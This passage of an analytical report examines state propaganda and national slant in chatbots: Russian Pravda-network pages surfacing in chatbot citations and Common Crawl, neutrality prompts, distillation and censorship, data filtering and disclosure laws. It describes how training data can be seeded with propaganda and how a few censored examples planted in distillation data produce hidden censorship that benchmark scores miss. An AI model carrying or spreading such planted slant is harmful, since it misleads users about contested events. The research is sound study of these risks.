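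Data voids can't be the whole explanation either. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, although the other three chatbots received the same prompts and faced the same lack of coverage. The choice of search engine or the rules for filtering its results must also matter. Most of the false claims, however, came from Gemini, which supported them in 13.5 percent of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 cases. Only 4 of the 34 responses that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

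Later evidence doesn't settle who is right. UTS (2025), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, sided with the data void explanation after ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's claims as false, a test it rightly calls anecdotal. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two Pravda links in its 300 responses. FDD, testing in the same autumn, saw Claude cite Pravda on the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, although no Pravda site appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question. Casualty figures are not an obscure subject, so a data void is a poor explanation for that case.

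Pages from the Pravda network also appear in Common Crawl, a collection of web text that companies use to train models. English-language Pravda pages there rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). DFRLab attributes the increase partly to how the sites guide crawlers to their pages. It says the pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence doesn't support this. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, and the model DFRLab examined, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from no later than 2023, before most Pravda articles were published.

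DFRLab's other results suggest that such efforts often fail. Llama could complete an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But Llama couldn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. A pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge mostly failed because its pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archived copies are missing that text.

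The Pravda network can fill a gap in news coverage, and chatbots can come to cite it, whether or not its operators intended to reach them. The operators' intent matters more for diplomacy and sanctions than for explaining the citations.

### Does search reduce the slant learned in training?

Search probably helps chatbots correct false stories about recent events. The stories in the NPR test were at most eight months old, so the models can't have learned much about them in training and must have found most of the corrections online. But search can't help in this way if nobody has published a correction. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

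Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard found chatbots gave false information in 35 percent of their answers to prompts about the news in 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Claude's rate didn't change. Chatbots had added web search in the meantime, but they had also stopped declining questions about news and politics, which could raise the rate by itself.

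Search's effect on framing is less certain. It may weaken the language effect if questions in Spanish and German lead to much the same pages, as they did in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test. That would help users whose own language has a controlled press. But all five languages in that test are Western European, with large and mostly free media. In Turkmen or Belarusian, a search restricted to the user's language would more likely resemble Li and colleagues' one-country condition and add to any slant the model already had. Even a broad search in English might tilt an answer, as English-language news and other material did in Khandoga and colleagues' forecasting experiment.

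A direct test would be fairly simple, because developers can usually turn a model's search on and off. Researchers could ask the same model about the same events in Turkmen and English, with and without search. If search reduces the slant, the answers in the two languages should be more alike when search is on. Researchers could then check the queries and pages behind each answer to see whether the model had found other accounts or only the same account in English.

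## Can national slant be removed from a model?

Remedies for national slant range from rewording the question to changing the pretraining text. Web search changes what a model reads before it answers, but not the model itself. So far, developers have had more success removing refusals than changing how a model describes events. People also disagree about what a corrected description would look like.

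### Asking for neutrality

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models, using 109 historical events that each involved two of the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the model read a short neutral description and two rival accounts, one from each country's point of view. It then had to choose the correct account, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were incorrect or misleading.

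The basic question didn't name the country behind each account. A second version added a line asking for an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, and a third named the countries. The table gives results for the events between the United States and China, with the share choosing the American account first and the Chinese one second:

| Model | Basic question | Asked to be unbiased | Countries named |
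|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% / 19% | 83% / 17% | 71% / 21% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% / 14% | 67% / 14% | 14% / 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% / 21% | 36% / 17% | 24% / 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% / 24% | 24% / 21% | 38% / 14% |

Each percentage seems to come from 14 events, each asked about three times, so the request for neutrality changed only one to four of each model's 42 answers. An appendix to the paper gives a more favorable account of such prompts, but its English results don't support that. The share of "equally correct" answers rose in five of the 24 combinations of model and country pair, fell in four and stayed the same in 15.

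Instructions can greatly change these models' answers when they specify which side to favor. When the researchers told them to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese account at least 93 percent of the time. "Be unbiased" doesn't specify a side, and a model that prefers the American account may have no information that identifies this preference as a bias.

The researchers also swapped the country names, so that China's account was labeled as America's and vice versa. The share of answers calling both accounts incorrect or misleading rose from 0 to 43 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 5 to 76 percent for Llama. Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models may have been confused. But that answer was arguably right, because an American position presented as China's is misleading. The swap therefore doesn't show whether the models were reacting to the names or to the content.

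Some of the preference for American accounts may also be reasonable. In the paper's example, on the Greek Civil War, the American account mentions the Truman Doctrine and aid to the Greek government, while the Soviet one speaks vaguely of "external interference". A model could prefer the first because it is more specific. (The researchers used Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini to draft some of the texts, then edited them.)

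Giving a model other sources may reduce slant more than an instruction does. Colville and colleagues asked two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions, one without internet access and one on the company's international website. The offline version kept to the official line on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, while the online version gave balanced answers and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. But the online version also cut off some other answers and replaced them with refusals. It may also have had extra training, so search may not explain the difference.

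### Training the model further

Companies often adapt a model by distillation, in which a "teacher" model generates training examples for a "student" model, usually a smaller one. If the teacher is Chinese, the student might inherit its censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that distils models for financial firms. The answer from the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. The student's answer was that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

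CTGT used DeepSeek as a teacher to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an American model, only on finance, according to the company's own account by cgorlla, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. The experiment didn't undo any censorship. CTGT then asked the teacher and students 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a Chinese subject with a similar foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward famine and the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four model judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two subjects differed by 45 points, while every student stayed within 1 point of the model it started from.

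Critics replied that nobody should expect lessons in finance to teach a model anything about China, but earlier experiments on "subliminal learning" had given a reason to check. They found that a student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls from nothing but sequences of numbers. This effect seems to require a teacher and student from the same model family, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS belong to different families. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese student model.

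Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested what happens when the training examples do mention China. They collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored but other models answered. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on Qwen and Llama bases, censored at most 0.3 percent of them. The researchers then distilled their own model from 1,000 examples and added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The new model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a developer checking only those scores wouldn't have noticed the censorship.

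Colville and colleagues examined companies that had built their own models on Chinese ones. The Japanese company Abeja used Qwen2.5. When its model was asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the answers came back in Chinese, and one described the model as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Zetrix, a Malaysian company, built its chatbot NurAI on DeepSeek V3. When testers asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", NurAI gave balanced information, but when they misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

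The starting model and the content of the lessons explain most of the difference between these results:

| Starting model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (US) | DeepSeek's answers on finance | No censorship inherited |
| Qwen and Llama | About 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | At most 0.3% of prompts censored |
| Qwen2.5 | 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 censored answers on Taiwan | 95.5% of Taiwan questions censored |
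| Qwen2.5 (Abeja) | Adaptation for Japanese users | Official positions on Xinjiang remained |

GPT-OSS had no Chinese censorship to remove and learned nothing about China. Abeja's model inherited Qwen's account of Xinjiang, and improving its Japanese wouldn't change that account. The tests also differed: Naseh and colleagues looked for refusals and stock patriotic replies, while China Media Project also looked for answers that list achievements and confine criticism to a single heading. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models could therefore easily pass the first test and fail the second.

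Neither Abeja nor Zetrix seems to have set out mainly to remove a Chinese slant, so their products can't show that removing one is impossible. Perplexity, an American search company, did try, retraining R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. The resulting model, R1-1776, refused none of the 10,030 prompts and gave no stock replies. But removing censorship doesn't ensure that the answers are accurate. When Naseh's team got the original R1 to answer the same prompts, GPT-4.1 judged R1's answers more accurate 58 percent of the time. In one case, GPT-4.1 found that Perplexity's model had wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it favoured the researchers' own method and relied on model judges.

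Researchers can also intervene inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) locates an internal feature linked to "Chinese government alignment" in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and measures its effect on their answers to 30 neutrally worded questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work that deleted the parameters most closely tied to censorship with little loss of general ability. It concludes that R1's censorship is neither a "thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent part of the model. However, Colville's team found guidance in versions that other developers had "uncensored", and cites cases where compressing a retrained model brought the censorship back.

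### Changing the training text

Developers can try to keep state media out of a model's training data. Tilde, the Latvian company behind *TildeOpen LLM*, excluded banned websites but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which removed about 5 percent of its Russian documents.

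A filter like this can't distinguish propaganda from the work of exiled Russian journalists who write about the same war. It may therefore remove the best Russian-language evidence against the Kremlin's account. The five benchmarks for the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, so they don't show whether the filter changed how the model describes the war.

Filtering by website would keep exiles' writing but miss most of the Chinese state's wording, which appears on other sites. It would also remove a sizeable share of the text in small languages. Removing just the outlets labelled as controlled would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur pages in the web data that Li and colleagues searched. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that, after training, developers can't readily remove the effect of particular text without damaging the model.

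A developer could keep all the text and label each article with its outlet's name and ownership, so that the model learns who made each claim. This addresses what Waight's team calls laundering, in which government text loses its source and reappears as an apparently objective statement. Li's dataset already contains such labels, but they don't cover copies of the articles on other websites. There seems to be no test of whether a model trained on labelled articles frames events differently.

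Licensing independent news would add a competing account rather than remove one. But it would probably favour large publishers in rich countries, whose reporting also has national habits, such as following the range of opinion among officials. There is also little independent journalism in Turkmen to license.

### Making languages agree

A developer could also train a model to give the same answer in every language. This would prevent a Chinese speaker from getting a more favourable account of Beijing than an English speaker does. But it could hide state influence without removing it. Waight's team detects that influence in closed models by comparing answers across languages, so its audits would miss the influence if the answers in every language had moved equally towards the state's account.

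Making a model's answers match across languages would also require someone to decide which language's answer to keep. English would be the likely choice because models are trained on more text in English than in any other language, and American and British assumptions would then spread to answers in other languages. Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. When Li's team gave models articles from all the claimants to a territory, the answers became more consistent but agreed less with Wikipedia. Some differences between languages are also useful, since a parent asking in Danish about vaccinations probably wants the Danish schedule.

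Showing a model both sides' accounts of an event doesn't reliably make it favor the same side in every language. Salnikov and colleagues call the differences between languages marginal, but in their detailed results, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one for 79 percent of events in English and 57 percent in Chinese. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, choosing the American account for 29 percent in English and 50 percent in Chinese. These differences are too large to call marginal, though with only 14 events, neither is firm evidence.

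### What companies have to disclose

If developers can't remove a slant, they can at least tell users where a model came from. Colville and colleagues want the EU to require every company that offers a chatbot to name the model it runs on. The licences of many open Chinese models don't require this.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which model it runs on. Developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, must publish a summary of their training content. The Act doesn't require a chatbot's account of a war to be balanced. Colville's team also points out that a company that substantially retrains a model takes on the heavier duties of a "provider", so leaving a Chinese model as it is can mean less paperwork than correcting it. Since their report, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027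 and August 2028, but those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and public services, not ordinary questions about the news.

No federal law in the United States requires private chatbots to be politically neutral or to name their underlying model, and a neutrality rule would probably conflict with the First Amendment. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. An executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Many Americans would call that choice political. The order is far weaker than China's licensing rules, but it shows how a government can write its own views into its definition of neutrality.

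A model's origin is a poor guide to its answers, because models from the same country differ widely. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if its teacher model was Chinese and that model's own teacher was American. A "contains DeepSeek" label might scare users away from CTGT's student model, which showed no inherited censorship. Still, naming the underlying model would give auditors a place to start.

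Those audits need to cover many languages. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. They had chosen prompts that R1 censored in English, which partly explains the lower rates in other languages. Every audit also needs an answer key, and a company can train its model on published questions. If auditors reported the answers alongside the scores, readers could at least challenge the scoring.

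### Many models or one neutral one

Noels and colleagues, whose team includes Tijl De Bie, share his doubts about a single neutral model. They ask who decides which content is harmful, and with what mandate. They fear that strict rules would limit free expression and divide people into ideological silos. They would prefer a market with models from many regions and political outlooks, including open models, and published tests so that users can choose.

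Having many national models could produce the same silos. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had built on Qwen2.5. In English, it described abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Such a model adds to the diversity of models worldwide, but it gives its own public one more official source. A choice of models helps people only if they can use several and have a reason to compare them.

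Users may also have less choice than the number of products suggests. In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on Qwen models. Three chatbots with different names may all be versions of Qwen.
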